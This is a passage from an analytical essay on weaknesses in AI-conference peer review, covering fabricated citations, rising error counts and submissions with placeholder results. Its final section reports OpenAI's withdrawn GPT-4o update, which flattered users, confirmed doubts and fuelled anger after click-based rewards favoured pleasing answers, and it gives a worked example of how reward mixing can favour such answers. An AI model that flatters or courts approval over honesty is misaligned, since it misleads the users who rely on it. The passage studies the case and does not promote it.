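Few reviewers seem to consider checking references their job. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of the 94 researchers who responded, 86 held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations and only 3 held reviewers responsible. The sample is small, but the "Firstname Lastname" citations also suggest that reviewers often don't check, since anyone reading the reference list would have seen them. Authors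 may also have introduced some invented citations after review, when they prepared the final versions of their papers.

These counts therefore don't give a detection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many invented citations the reviewers saw, including those in papers they rejected and those they persuaded authors to remove. Comparing two audits of the same papers could help estimate how many invented citations both missed, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by comparing two catches, but the estimate would be too low if both audits missed the same kinds.

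The rise in invented citations is also weak evidence that authors have learned to exploit reviewers. An author isn't penalized for a fake reference that nobody checks, but the reference seldom makes the paper more likely to be accepted. In the two-rater example, too, a flaw didn't become more common relative to correct outputs just because raters overlooked it. Something else must have increased the number of fake references, and AI writing tools are the obvious candidate. All 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested invented citations, at rates from 14 to 95 percent.

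Xu and colleagues say the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase. They found sixteen papers that cited AugMix, a well-known work, under the same wrong title, which OpenReview's citation button produces. Authors can also copy a false reference from an earlier paper without using AI. Ansari traced one of GPTZero's 100 citations to an early draft of another paper.

Once ICLR's organizers assigned people to look for fabricated references, they could catch many of them. For the 2026 conference, software checked references against databases and the web, area chairs examined those it flagged, and program chairs then checked them again. The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let its authors appeal. Russinovich and colleagues reported that automatic checking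 cost about four cents per paper in one of their scans.

This blind spot was easy to reduce because software can check whether a cited paper exists. The same software would accept a real paper that doesn't support the claim it's cited for. The NeurIPS board is right that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may only have asked an AI to format a half-remembered citation, but a real reference that contradicts the author's claim could do more harm.

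### Mistakes per paper as submissions grew

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations, and tables that didn't match the text. They excluded matters of taste such as novelty. GPT-5 then made a second pass to remove objections that looked unfounded.

| Where the papers appeared | Mistakes per paper in the earliest period | Mistakes per paper in 2025 |
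|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR, a machine learning journal | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 |

The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of those errors. If those rates held everywhere, a NeurIPS paper from 2025 would contain about eight mistakes, since 5.9 × 0.83 / 0.60 is roughly 8.2. This correction is rough because the 60 percent comes from planted errors. Most of the mistakes were minor, but 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or reproduce the work.

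Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase at NeurIPS, because mistakes also became more common in the first ten pages alone. But the checker may be better at finding errors in recent topics, or newer papers may fit more mathematics into the same space. Bianchi and colleagues had people verify the checker's overall accuracy, but that accuracy could still have changed from year to year.

Over the same period, submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, and submissions to ICLR grew from about 1,000 in 2018 to more than 19,500 in 2026. The NeurIPS chairs recruited enough reviewers to keep up, 20,518 in 2025, but they warn that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers. They also had more first-time area chairs. The acceptance rate stayed about the same, at 24.5 percent.

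Published papers show only the mistakes left after review. A rise in those mistakes could mean that overworked reviewers caught a smaller share, or that authors made more, perhaps because they rushed to meet deadlines or used AI tools that introduced errors. If the rise was steady, as Bianchi and colleagues describe, some of it came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Without the original submissions, we can't tell these explanations apart.

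The total number of mistakes also doesn't show whether authors adapted to their reviewers. If they did, mistakes that reviewers tend to overlook should have increased faster than those they usually catch. If everyone became more hurried, both kinds should have increased. Comparing the mix of mistakes from year to year would test this better than counting them.

AI tools may also let authors submit work with much less effort. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholders or notes about unfinished results. Some have blanks, but several have full tables of numbers with notes telling the authors to replace them with real measurements before submitting. The abstract of a preprint he found reports a 100 percent success rate taken from a table labeled "Planning scenario, not measured results".

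Shah cautions that the notes don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. Twenty papers is also a tiny share of a conference this size, and they are submissions, not accepted papers. But if a researcher can produce a complete manuscript before running the experiments, each attempt at publication takes very little work, and authors could make many more attempts, as models in training already do.

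### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of a deployed chatbot learning to please its judges is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had started to flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

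OpenAI trains its models with rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 0.6 and 0.9. Under the main reward alone, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher. If clicks make up half of the total, the honest answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.85, so training favors the flattering answer. This happens whenever clicks make up more than 40 percent of the total.

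OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the standard tests measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update, and those ratings can't reveal a flaw that users like.

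The clicks came from users, so the incident is not direct evidence about paid raters. A rater usually judges someone else's conversation, follows written instructions and may compare several answers. The company can tell raters to mark down flattery and check whether they do. A user clicks only if he wants to and doesn't have to explain why. He is also reacting to an answer about his own plans or feelings, and praise is probably more persuasive to the person being praised.

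Users also know things that raters don't. A programmer can report that the suggested code failed, and someone asking for advice knows whether the answer dealt with the real problem. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But collecting more clicks doesn't correct for a widespread liking for agreement. Raters may share that liking to some degree, though we can't tell how much from this episode. OpenAI doesn't say whether the main reward, which had restrained the flattery, came from raters, an AI judge or something else.

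The cause is uncertain too. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Measuring how much the clicks contributed would require training otherwise identical models with and without them. The experiments with planted grading errors made this kind of comparison for simple tasks, but OpenAI's accounts don't describe one for GPT-4o.

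OpenAI recognized the flattery within three days of starting the release and took about another day to withdraw the update, far faster than most journals correct a paper. But this flattery was obvious enough to notice from early use. A smaller shift toward agreement could also win more approval from users and might never prompt anyone to investigate, so we can't use the number of known incidents to estimate how often such shifts occur.
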